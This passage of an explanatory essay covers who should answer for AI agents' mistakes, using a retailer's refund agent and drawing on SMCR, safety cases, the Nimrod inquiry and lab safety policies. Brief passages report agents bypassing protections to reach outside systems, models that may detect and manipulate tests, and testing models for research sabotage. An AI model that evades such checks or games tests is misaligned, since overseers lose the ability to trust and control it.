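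Two companies in IMDA's guidance had to deal with such differences. Stability Solutions runs 26 internal agents with broad access to company information. It restricted its first agent for outsiders to a special set of data and had employees vet incoming questions. Cyber Sierra's agent, which fills in security questionnaires, gave inaccurate answers when its source material included expired documents. The company fixed this by reorganising the documents and labelling which were current, rather than changing the agent.

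Defenders of the view can reply that an owner should approve a configuration for a stated setting, and that a new department counts as a change. This is consistent with IMDA's advice to trigger a review when the business setting shifts. But this approach also makes the owner's job much larger. Cyber Sierra repaired the documents, and an engineering lead may have no authority over another department's records.

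Several agents together can also cause a problem that none would cause alone. IMDA gives the example of a customer-support agent that offers refunds to resolve complaints quickly and a revenue-protection agent that blocks refunds above a threshold. If the retailer ran both, a customer could receive a written promise of a $400 refund from one agent and a refusal from the other. Both agents might have passed every test, and each owner could correctly say that their agent had worked as approved.

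## The view that someone should own each class of outcomes

On this view, the organisation lists the kinds of result it wants to prevent and assigns each one to a single person, who answers for every instance, whatever the cause. The head of payments would own wrongful payments, including the $48,000 that the retailer lost on the day the date format changed. Whoever owned broken promises to customers would answer for the $400 refund that one agent promised and another refused, even if both agents had worked as approved.

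### Starting from the result

One attraction of this view is that someone is accountable before the cause is known. The retailer could take a week to establish that the sub-agent had misread the dates, and during that week the finance manager and the engineering lead could suspect each other. The head of payments would be accountable from the first bad refund. She would have to stop the payments, explain the loss and try to recover the money, and could look for the cause at the same time.

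She also couldn't hide behind complexity, since a payment is no less wrongful because five sub-agents had a part in it.

The best argument for the view is that someone who owns wrongful payments can spend money wherever it prevents the most loss. An engineering lead who has to prevent bad refunds will probably work on the agent, and a finance manager on the policy, because those are the things they control. Suppose days like the bad one come twice a year and cost $96,000. Checking every payment by hand would take 13 people, who might miss most of the errors. Stopping the agent when the day's refunds run $10,000 above normal would cut the yearly loss to about $20,000, and it would limit losses from fraud as well as from a misread date. At Knight Capital, someone who answered for trading losses across the whole firm would have had a strong reason to make the account's $2 million limit stop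 the router.

### Liability without fault

Strict liability similarly holds some companies responsible for results by making them pay for harm whether or not anyone was careless. English courts have applied a form of it since the 1860s to landowners who keep dangerous things that escape, and many countries apply it to makers of defective products. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It will apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The injured person must still show that the product was defective and caused the harm. Only individuals can claim, so the retailer couldn't use the directive to recover its $48,000 from the tool supplier.

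Economists who study the law note that strict liability affects how much people do an activity, as well as how carefully. Suppose the retailer takes every reasonable precaution, but the agent's errors on electrical goods still cost $1.50 a case more than clerks' errors would, while the agent saves only $1.20 a case in staff time. An owner who answered for the losses would give those cases back to the clerks, but one who answered only for carelessness could keep using the agent.

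Some newer AI laws do much less than this, removing one defense without making anyone liable. One example is California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026. It created *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

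The person suing still has to prove the rest of the case. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, found no defendant who had won with this defence and cited Air Canada's failed attempt. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that courts might exclude any evidence about an AI system, even when it was relevant to causation, foreseeability or someone else's fault. The final law expressly allows such evidence. One supporter, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, wanted a full liability regime for AI and acknowledged that the bill didn't create one.

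Suppose a Californian customer sues the retailer for negligence over a wrongful refusal. The retailer couldn't defend itself by saying that the agent had acted alone, but it could argue that nobody could have foreseen the new date format. If the court agreed, her claim might fail. Under strict liability, that argument would usually help the retailer much less.

Utah passed a similar rule in 2024, but only for its consumer protection laws. A company accused of breaking them can't defend itself by saying that generative AI made the statement or committed the act.

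The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commission's Office (ICO), takes the same position under existing law. On 8 October 2026 it said it had made enquiries of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments of agents. In some reported cases, agents had bypassed protections and reached outside systems. Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, quotes the ICO's Richard Nevinson as saying that agents' autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". Neely (2026), in *AI agents*, notes that the ICO hasn't found anyone in breach. The ICO has also called for evidence to help it write guidance and a statutory code.

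The ICO had already written in January that organisations remain responsible for the data protection compliance of agentic AI they develop, deploy or integrate. But it also listed a new difficulty in working out who in the supply chain is the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, and who is a "processor" acting on the controller's behalf. Ruling out the excuse therefore doesn't settle which company answers, let alone which person inside it.

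### The UK's Senior Managers Regime

UK financial regulators do insist that a person be responsible. Parliament created the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SMCR) after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators struggled to penalise bank executives who said they hadn't known what their subordinates were doing. The regime first applied to banks in 2016 and covered most other authorised firms by the end of 2019.

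A senior manager normally needs a regulator's approval before starting the job. The application includes a statement of responsibilities, which sets out the parts of the business the manager answers for, and the firm must update it when those responsibilities change significantly. Banks and the largest other firms must also put a senior manager in overall charge of each activity. If a manager leaves unexpectedly, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) now gives the firm 12 weeks to apply for approval of a replacement. The replacement can do the job until the regulator decides.

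These statements mostly list business areas, not results. The regime still resembles outcome ownership because a manager can be penalized when the firm breaks a regulatory requirement in an area the manager was responsible for, regardless of which employee or program caused the breach.

According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, regulators can act against a senior manager over a breach only if the manager failed to take the steps regulators could reasonably expect to prevent it or stop it continuing. Parliament first planned to make managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but it abandoned that plan in 2016, so the regulator has to prove that they didn't.

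Another law firm, Doyle Clayton, explains that senior managers must also follow extra conduct rules. One requires them to take reasonable steps to ensure that they delegate to an appropriate person and oversee the work effectively. A head of payments at a bank could delegate refunds to an engineering lead who runs an agent, but probably not to the agent itself.

An IT failure at TSB Bank shows how the test works. In 2018 the bank moved its customers' records to a new platform, and many customers lost access to their accounts. The Prudential Regulation Authority fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 in 2023. He had relied on the platform supplier's assurances that its own subcontractors were ready, without ensuring that TSB tested those assurances properly. The regulator didn't have to show that he had personally introduced a fault. An owner of wrongful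 payments who accepted the model developer's assurance that a new version was safe, without checking it, could face a similar penalty.

### What UK regulators now expect for AI

The FCA doesn't plan to write AI-specific rules and expects firms to manage AI under existing ones, including the SMCR, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised this as a "wait-and-see" approach. It asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year how much assurance senior managers need about their firms' AI. *AI agents and the SMCR* (2026), an article by the software vendor Aveni, quotes a remark in the committee's report by the FCA's David Geale that individuals are "on the hook" for harm to consumers through AI. In June, Aveni complained that the FCA had confirmed managers were responsible without telling them what that required.

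In October the FCA followed with *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice from its supervision and testing programmes. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, said in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that it shed little light on what the regulator expects. In November the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) addressed agents directly and set out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) describes the regulator's message as a reminder that the obligations stay with the business and its senior managers.

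There is little doubt about who answers, but it is much less clear what counts as a reasonable step when an agent makes 120,000 sub-decisions a day. Firms may not find out until a regulator brings a case.

### Australia's use case owners

The Australian government assigns owners to AI use cases, which are smaller units than classes of outcomes. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountability* requires each government body to register an accountable owner for every use case that the government's AI policy covers. The owner answers for assessing the use case's impact, monitoring it and revisiting the assessment when necessary. The register records the owner's name and email address, what the AI does and how risky it is. The body sends the register to the agency every six months.

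At the retailer, "deciding refund requests with an AI agent" would be one use case. It covers all 3,000 daily cases, so it is wider than a task such as one clerk's batch. Wrongful payments are a wider class still, because they include clerks' mistakes and any refund that the billing system pays twice. If the support agent were a separate use case, it could also be unclear which of the two owners answers for the broken $400 promise.

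The Australian owner's duties mostly concern assessment and monitoring. The register must show when the owner last updated the impact assessment. Its minimum fields don't include how often the system has gone wrong, so an owner could fill in every field correctly in a month with 600 bad refunds.

The standard also lets government bodies split accountability, for example between business and technology areas. This brings in people who understand the system, but it gives up the rule that exactly one person is accountable. On balance, the use case is a better unit for tracking AI projects than for holding someone accountable for their results.

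### An allowance for errors

A retailer with 90,000 cases a month will make some wrongful payments, so an owner who had to prevent every one would fail in her first week. Engineers who keep online services running allow for some failure by using an error budget, a practice Google popularised. The team sets a target, such as a service that works 99.9% of the time. The remaining 0.1%, about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, is the budget. Developers may release new features until they have used up the budget, and then they work on reliability instead.

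Suppose the head of payments tolerates wrongful refunds in 0.2% of cases, which allows 180 a month, or six a day. The 600 on the bad day would use up 3.3 months' allowance (600 ÷ 180), a clear reason to halt the agent. If the bad refunds came evenly over a ten-hour day, halting the agent when it reached 180, after three hours, would limit the loss to $14,400.

The $10,000 limit on unusual spending would have stopped the agent sooner than the error budget. The error budget is more useful for mistakes that never make a day look unusual, such as the 60 refunds a day that the agent pays if it reads "bought" as "delivered". Those refunds would use up the month's budget in three days.

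The retailer could restart the agent after fixing the date-reading fault, so halting it needn't mean losing its use for 3.3 months. The retailer could then withhold any new permissions or tools until the error count had stayed low for some time.

All of this depends on someone counting the errors, and nobody knew there were any on the bad day. The owner would need a person to compare a random sample of cases with the original receipts. To be 95% confident that the true error rate was below 0.2%, that person would have to check about 1,500 cases and find no errors (0.998^1500 ≈ 0.05). At two minutes per case, that would take 50 hours a month.

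A monthly estimate is too slow to catch a sudden failure, so the checker could also take 20 random cases every hour and halt the agent if two or more were wrong. On a day when a fifth of cases are bad, the first sample has a 93% chance of triggering the halt. At the tolerated error rate the chance is below 0.1%, so ten samples a day would produce a false alarm about every four or five months. Checking these cases would take 40 minutes of every hour, which is most of one person's job, but it would also provide far more than the 1,500 cases needed for the monthly estimate.

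A budget for wrongful payments also gives its owner a bad incentive. The head of payments could stay within it by having the agent refuse every doubtful case, which would deny some customers money they are owed. The retailer should therefore count wrongful refusals too, and preferably make her answer for both. Some harms, such as refusing customers because of their race, shouldn't have an allowance at all.

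### Punishing people for bad luck

The head of payments might set the limits, pay for the sampling and still lose $48,000 because a supplier changed a date format overnight. It seems unfair to punish her for that, and if a retailer did so, sensible people might refuse the job or its staff might hide their errors.

Defenders of outcome ownership can reply that she owes an explanation and a repair for every wrongful payment, but should face a penalty only if she failed to take reasonable steps. This is roughly the UK's compromise. The reply is persuasive, but it gives up part of the view's original attraction. Nobody has to trace the cause before she stops the agent, but someone does have to find out what she knew and what she could have done before the retailer punishes her. (Psychologists have studied separately whether people decide better when others judge their results or their methods.)

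Chance also affects whether the agent stays within its error budget. If errors are independent and average exactly 180 a month, the count will fall between about 154 and 206 in 19 months out of 20. The agent would go over budget in nearly half of all months without getting any worse. The owner should therefore aim well below the tolerance, and her managers shouldn't treat a month with 190 errors as strong evidence of a problem. Six hundred errors in a day is far more than chance would produce.

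### Classes that overlap or miss something

If the agent pays one customer's refund to another customer's card and emails the details to the wrong person, the mistake is both a wrongful payment and a leak of personal data. The owners of those two classes might each leave it to the other. The retailer can hold both responsible, since recovering the money and telling the customer about the leak are different jobs, but it would still need a rule for who leads the response.

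New kinds of harm are harder to assign, because nobody creates a class for something they haven't thought of. Safety engineers have the same problem when they list hazards. If the refund agent began falsely telling customers that a rival's kettles catch fire, the retailer might find it had owners for payments, refusals and personal data but none for defamation.

The British rule that every activity must have a responsible senior manager suggests a partial answer. The retailer could give its chief operating officer a residual class, covering any harm from automated decisions that nobody else owns. When such a harm occurred, the officer would have to deal with it and then create a separate class for harms of that kind. This ensures that somebody responds, but it does little to prevent the first instance, because nobody can set a tolerance or a stopping rule for a harm they haven't imagined.

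### Owners too senior to control anything

The wider the class, the more senior its owner has to be, and the less she is likely to know about the agent. The head of payments, for example, can't change how a sub-agent reads dates. HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026) reports that critics in UK finance call it unduly burdensome to hold senior managers accountable for AI systems they don't fully understand. The FCA considers it reasonable to expect some understanding from them. The consultants Finn, Stringer and Nakvi, in *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far?*, note that the SMCR never required senior managers to do everything personally. They add that the Mills Review, a study of AI and the future of financial services, would keep the regime's foundation while accepting that it must evolve.

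Those answers work only if the owner's powers match the class of outcomes she owns. The head of payments needs to be able to halt the agent without the engineering lead's permission, pay for safeguards in departments she doesn't run, and get error counts from someone who doesn't work for the engineering lead. She doesn't need to know how the sub-agent processes a date. The retailer can check whether it has given her enough power by asking whether she could have stopped the agent by late morning on the bad day, using only the figures that would have reached her by then.

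She would also be right to ask for evidence before taking the job. An error budget reveals a problem only after the agent has started making mistakes, so someone should first have to show her why the agent is likely to make fewer than 180 a month.

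## The view that the owner is whoever signs the safety case

Safety engineers normally provide the kind of evidence the head of payments wants in a safety case, which a senior person signs before the system starts work. People who hold this view would make the signatory the owner, who answers for the decision to let the agent run and therefore for what it does while it stays within the conditions of the case.

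One signature would then cover all 120,000 sub-decisions in a day. A standing policy covers as many, but it only sets out what the agent should do, while a safety case has to give reasons to believe the agent will do it.

### How a safety case is built

A safety case begins with a top claim, such as "this aircraft is safe to fly on patrol". That claim is too broad to test, so the author divides it into sub-claims that someone can test or inspect, like "leaking fuel can't reach a hot surface". Each sub-claim needs evidence, such as test results, calculations or inspection records.

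The author also has to explain why the evidence supports each sub-claim, and why the sub-claims together establish the top claim. This explanation, called the argument, is easy to leave out. For example, evidence that an agent got 1,000 test cases right supports a claim about tomorrow's cases only if there is reason to think that those cases will resemble the tests.

The safety case states its operating conditions, because an aircraft that is safe on patrol may not be safe in a desert sandstorm. It should also list the events that would void it, such as a new engine or a kind of leak the argument had ruled out. After such an event, the operator has to stop or produce a new argument, even if nobody has been harmed.

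### A safety case for the refund agent

Suppose the top claim in the retailer's safety case has two parts. The first is that when the agent decides requests of up to $500 for ordinary household goods, it will pay wrongly in no more than 0.2% of cases a month, the equivalent of the 180 errors that the head of payments allows. The second is that no single fault will cost more than about $10,000 before the agent stops. The chief operating officer signs the safety case because all the departments involved report to that office.

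| Sub-claim | Evidence | Owner | Void if |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy gives one answer in the cases the agent may decide | Two people separately decide 1,000 past cases and compare answers | Finance manager | The policy changes |
| The agent reads order records correctly | The agent reads 6,000 past orders whose details the retailer has already confirmed | Engineering lead | The model changes, or the order-history tool changes its output |
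| The agent pays the right amount to the right card | A program matches 6,000 trial payments to their orders | Head of payments | The payment system changes |
| Clerks send the agent only the cases it may decide | Staff check 6,000 cases from past batches | Customer-service manager | The retailer starts selling a new kind of goods |
| The agent stops when the day's refunds run $10,000 above normal | Trial runs with deliberately bad cases | Head of payments | Normal spending shifts, as it does after Christmas |

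Each of the first four sub-claims gets 0.05% of cases, or 45 a month, which is a quarter of the error allowance. The chance that at least one of several things goes wrong can't exceed the sum of their separate chances, whether or not they share a cause. So if each stays within 0.05%, the total stays within 0.2%.

Showing that an error rate is below 0.05% takes about 6,000 cases without an error, four times as many as the head of payments' monthly sample. The finance manager has only 1,000. Even if his two readers never disagreed, those cases would show only that the rate was probably below 0.3%, six times his allowance. A rate of 0.3% would mean 270 wrong refunds a month, costing $21,600.

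An independent reviewer should notice the gap. The chief operating officer must then decide whether to pay for two people to each read the 6,000 cases, which would take 400 hours in total at two minutes per case. The alternative is to accept the remaining risk by signing with the gap written down and relying on monthly sampling to catch any excess. The owner of each sub-claim answers for whether it is true, and the signatory answers for whether the sub-claims are enough.

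Even the smaller test would probably have shown that "bought" was ambiguous, because the two readers would have had to ask which date the policy meant. The finance manager could then have settled the question before the agent paid anyone.

### The claim that the date format broke

After the date format changed, the engineering lead's sub-claim that the agent reads order records correctly no longer held. The 6,000 test orders all had dates in the old format, so the results gave no reason to trust the agent with the new one. On the bad day it misread a fifth of its cases, 400 times the error rate the sub-claim allowed.

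The table lists a change in the tool's output as an event that voids the case, so once the new format arrived, the retailer was running the agent without a valid safety case and didn't know it. Listing an event is only useful if someone will find out when it happens. The engineering lead should already have had an automatic date check in place to detect this one.

The engineering lead would answer for the missing check, and the chief operating officer for signing without asking how anyone would learn that the format had changed. The stopping rule would still have limited the day's bad refunds to about 125. That is within the month's allowance of 180, so the top claim could have held even though a sub-claim failed, if the rest of the month went well.

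### What the Nimrod safety case missed

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod, a maritime patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and touched a very hot pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led an inquiry, and the government published his report, *The Nimrod Review*, in October 2009.

BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, a Ministry of Defence project team did the third, and the technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. In the review's executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

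BAE had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and the fire hazard from the hot pipe was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that the work was complete and deliberately didn't disclose how much remained. The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge, didn't read BAE's reports carefully, and later rated the fire hazard "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the reports.

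One organisation was responsible for writing the safety case, another for accepting it and a third for checking it, so each could assume that another had done the hard thinking. Haddon-Cave blamed ten people as well as the organisations: three at BAE, three on the project team, two at QinetiQ and two senior officials who had overseen cuts and reorganisation in defence logistics.

He also found that people widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. He thought the rupture of a hot-air duct on another Nimrod in November 2004 should have been a "wake up call". A good safety case would have listed such a rupture as an event requiring a new argument.

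Haddon-Cave (2017) added in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a lecture to nuclear engineers, that the people who operated the aircraft had no part in writing its safety case and that very few even knew it existed. The sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

This evidence is a problem for the view that the signatory should be the owner. Tiredness may explain some of the mistakes of Claude Code users who approved dangerous commands after seeing dozens of prompts, but the people who signed off the Nimrod case had years to consider one document. Haddon-Cave still didn't regard the method as useless, since he also concluded that a properly prepared case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

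### Duty holders who can refuse the risk

The review recommended an independent regulator for military aviation and called for named "duty holders" at three levels: the top of each service, the organisation operating the aircraft, and the unit. It also recommended making clear that anyone who delegates airworthiness authority remains responsible. The government set up the Military Aviation Authority in April 2010. The MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations* recorded the duty-holder structure as established, but this does not show that flying became safer.

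The MOD's *RA 1020* sets out the current rules. An operating duty holder, normally a two-star officer, owns the safety case for each type of aircraft in their area. Engineers and experienced operators advise, but the duty holder personally decides how much risk to accept. Any risk to life must be both tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, which means that reducing it further would take far more resources than the benefit justified. If the duty holder can't show this, routine flying has to stop.

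Several details of the rules would be useful to a retailer:

- The service chief appoints the duty holder by name, the duty holder formally accepts, and the regulator endorses the choice after looking at evidence of competence.
- Commanders responsible for delivering results may not direct or try to influence the duty holder's safety decisions.
- If someone overrules a duty holder's objection during budget planning, a named senior officer must own that decision, and it can't oblige the duty holder to accept the risk.
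- A group chaired by the duty holder examines the argument and its evidence at least once a year, and a new owner can't take over without a review of the case.

A duty holder's accountability is also limited by the safety case. If an operational commander orders an aircraft to fly outside the safety case's limits, the commander accepts the added risk unless the duty holder agrees to extend them. The commander must justify the decision, and the aircraft should operate outside the limits for no more than 72 hours except in the rarest circumstances.

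Suppose the retailer's sales director wants the refund agent to handle sofas during a holiday sale, before anyone has tested it on furniture. Under a similar rule, the chief operating officer could refuse to extend the safety case. If the board let the sales director go ahead, the sales director would answer for any sofa refunds the agent wrongly refused, and the permission would expire in three days. This would be a better record of who is responsible than an email chain in which everyone raises concerns but the launch still goes ahead.

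The retailer should have different people prepare, accept and check the safety case. The engineering lead, who knows the agent, can prepare much of it, and service clerks should help because they see the unusual situations. The chief operating officer accepts the risk. An internal auditor who reports to the board can check the case, provided the auditor reads the evidence, which QinetiQ did not do.

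### Moving accountability from the driver to a company

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets up a scheme for self-driving cars in Great Britain. It offers a legal model for taking accountability away from someone who no longer makes the decisions, such as the person inside a car that is driving itself.

The scheme starts with authorisation. Government safety principles must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Each vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually its manufacturer or software developer. According to the law firm CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, this company is responsible for how the vehicle drives. JD Supra's *Robotaxis, ADAS and the regulatory framework for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain* adds that the company must be of good repute and financial standing, so it can't be a shell company. In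 2022 the Law Commissions, whose work led to the Act, recommended that the company submit a safety case.

While the car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge" and, with some exceptions, cannot be prosecuted for offences arising from how it drives. Primary responsibility moves to the authorised company, as the law firm SHMA explains in *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*. The user must still take over when the car issues a proper request, and remains responsible for matters such as insurance.

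Some vehicles, such as an empty taxi on its way to a passenger, will have no user-in-charge. These also need a licensed operator to oversee the journey. So the company that put the vehicle forward answers for its driving, and the operator answers for its own duties in running the service.

The retailer's clerk is like the user-in-charge, with a few duties but no responsibility for a misread date. The retailer is more like the licensed operator. Nobody quite fills the role of the authorised company, because the model developer supplied a general-purpose model and never claimed that it could safely decide refunds. The retailer built the refund agent from that model, so it has to make that claim itself.

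The Act lets the government vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation. CMS notes that the government can also issue notices when a company breaks a requirement and road users suffer loss, damage or even "annoyance". These powers are a sensible response to a driving fault that repeats across a whole fleet, since prosecuting one passenger would leave every other car unchanged. But the Act mainly assigns accountability to companies, so each company still has to decide which of its managers answers for the driving.

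Most of this is not yet in operation, so nobody can tell how well the model works in practice. Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026) records that the part on permits for automated passenger services came into force on 15 May 2026. The official copy of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* marks the chapter on licensed operators as "prospective", meaning not yet in force. Much of the detail depends on secondary legislation, which Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing* (2026) described in February as still to come. An online encyclopedia article, *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, reports that the government planned for the Act to be operational from 2026 but in 2025 delayed this to late 2027.

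### Who signs at the AI laboratories

Frontier AI developers have begun to write documents that resemble safety cases for their own models. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July requires a "Risk Report" every three to six months. In each report, Anthropic must cover the threats it considered, the evidence about its models, the protections in place and the remaining risk, and explain why it believes the benefits justify that risk.

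Anthropic's experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee designated to implement the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment can go ahead. They send their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. If the argument relies heavily on the risk being small compared with the risk competitors already pose, the board and the trust must also approve the report.

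This arrangement names the people who accept the risk, which many companies fail to do. But it names two people, and a responsibility chart, read strictly, allows only one to be accountable, so it is still unclear which of them that is.

The policy also covers some agents that Anthropic uses only internally. A report must include internal models that pose significantly greater risks of serious misalignment or of automating AI research than the models in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes any model that Anthropic deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Without this rule, Anthropic could use such a model extensively before anyone outside the company had read about its risks.

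Outside review is required only in some cases. Anthropic must get at least one external reviewer when a report covers "highly capable" models and the public version omits information that matters to the risk assessment. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request a review, and it must approve the choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's change log (2026).

Other laboratories divide the work differently. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework extended its safety case reviews to some large-scale internal deployments.

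None of these documents would replace the retailer's own work. Anthropic's policy concerns catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons. A model that poses very little risk of that kind could still misread the dates in the order history.

### What the White House Accord adds

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which later White House statements list as SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

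1. Internal controls monitor the models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including whether they access technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

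The accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have the board committee meet by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

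The commitments are voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

The accord compares best with British military practice on checking. It calls for an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee, and the committee's independence could matter a good deal if an executive wants to hurry a release. But none of the accord's four layers includes a written argument that a model is safe enough, or a named person who accepts the remaining risk. An auditor could find that a monitoring system works as designed without anyone having to explain why that makes the model safe enough.

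### When the paperwork follows the decision

The Nimrod case is the critics' best example, but their complaint is broader. Haddon-Cave found that military safety cases were often so long and obscure that they hid the main hazards, partly because consultants wanted to justify their invoices. People writing safety cases tended to argue that equipment was safe when they should have looked for reasons it might not be. Auditors concentrated on whether people had followed the process. A former railway inspector had already told an inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash that auditors tended to "chase paper trails".

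The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate safety arguments and do little to make them true. Once the retailer has announced that its refund agent will launch on Monday, whoever drafts the safety case on Friday will be under pressure to conclude that the agent is safe.

Anthropic's rules leave some room for this. It can deploy a powerful model internally between reports and assess the decision in the next one. If it determines that an internal model presents significantly greater risks, it has 30 days from then to produce a separate analysis. The Responsible Scaling Officer must still approve relevant deployment decisions, but the full written argument may come afterwards. The policy's roughly annual outside audit also checks only whether Anthropic followed its procedures, the kind of audit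 that Haddon-Cave criticised. When Anthropic commissions external reviewers, they do examine the reasoning.

Haddon-Cave nevertheless called safety cases "invaluable" and recommended keeping them. He wanted organisations to write them in-house, keep them short and involve the people who operate the equipment. He also wanted to rename them "Risk Cases", to remind authors that they were managing risk and could not assume safety. He agreed with two York engineers, John McDermid and Tim Kelly, that an author should argue that "the risks are controlled", not that "the system is safe". The new wording is useful because the author must first name the risks.

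*Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* defends the approach against the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who had called the requirement to produce a safety case a prescriptive rule. Wilkinson replies that this is true only in a narrow sense, because the company chooses its own arguments and the regulator scrutinises them. That is a good defence for offshore oil platforms, where a regulator reads the case. The retailer has no such regulator, so its internal auditor would need the time and authority to argue against the case.

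Unlike fuel pipes, AI models may be able to detect and manipulate tests. Anthropic warns that this ability may grow, which would make good test results weaker evidence of good behaviour in use. The retailer can reduce this problem by testing the agent on real past cases that look the same as live ones. A laboratory testing whether a model would sabotage its research has a harder job, because it can't safely give the model a real opportunity to do so.

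Before signing, the chief operating officer could ask what the retailer had changed because of the safety case. A good answer would be that the finance manager had defined "bought" and the engineering lead had added a check on the date format. If nothing had changed, the officer should suspect that its writers had worked backward from the launch date, and send it back.

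## Does naming an owner improve conduct or only supply someone to blame?

Requiring a chief operating officer to sign a safety case improves conduct if the officer sends back a weak one, but an officer who signs it anyway has mostly given the retailer a person to blame. The same doubt applies to naming an owner for a task, a policy, a configuration or a class of outcomes.

People who favour naming an owner expect that person to look harder for the causes of a loss because they will have to explain it. Opponents argue that responsibility belongs to the organisation and its suppliers, and that naming an owner mainly creates a scapegoat.

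### The case for holding the organisation responsible

The retailer chose to automate refunds, keeps the savings in staff time and decides how much to spend on checks. No employee could repay the $48,000. The loss happened only because several things failed at once, including the new date format and the missing spending limit, and dismissing any one employee would have fixed none of them.

Naming an owner is also easy. The retailer can add a name to a register in a minute, whereas a spending limit takes engineering time. As SmarterArticles points out, a name is much easier to produce than a working division of responsibility among several companies, and a court, regulator or newspaper will look for the name first. Members of the MIT Sloan and BCG panel accused firms of laundering blame through their agents, but a firm can also shift blame onto a junior employee.

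Fear of blame can also lead people to withhold useful information. A clerk who notices an odd jump in refunds and expects to be blamed for it has a reason to keep quiet. US aviation authorities generally waive penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes, because they want to hear about a fault before it causes a crash.

The weakness of this view is that an organisation acts only through people. Nobody with the power to stop the Robodebt scheme acted on the lawyers' warning. AI may make this worse, as MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* cites growing evidence that people who use AI feel less responsible for the consequences of their decisions.

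Slides from HPI (2026), a German computing institute, present the philosopher Luciano Floridi's idea of "responsibility evaporation". The user intended the goal but not the harm, the operator configured the system but didn't choose the act, and the developer built the system but not this behaviour. Each is partly responsible, but none is responsible enough. SmarterArticles describes a similar framework from the journal *Digital Society*, a "responsibility cascade" in which moral responsibility is gradually lost over the steps of an agent's workflow. Both arguments are conceptual, and people can use them to conclude either that somebody must be named or that no single name could be right.

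### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) gave the worry about scapegoats its best-known name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technological system, despite having had only limited control over it.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Maintenance workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of water that removes heat from the reactor's cooling system. The reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve then jammed open, so cooling water drained out, and backup pipes couldn't replace it because someone had left valves closed after a test two days earlier. The operators thought there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps.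 The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than 16 hours, and over a third of the uranium core melted.

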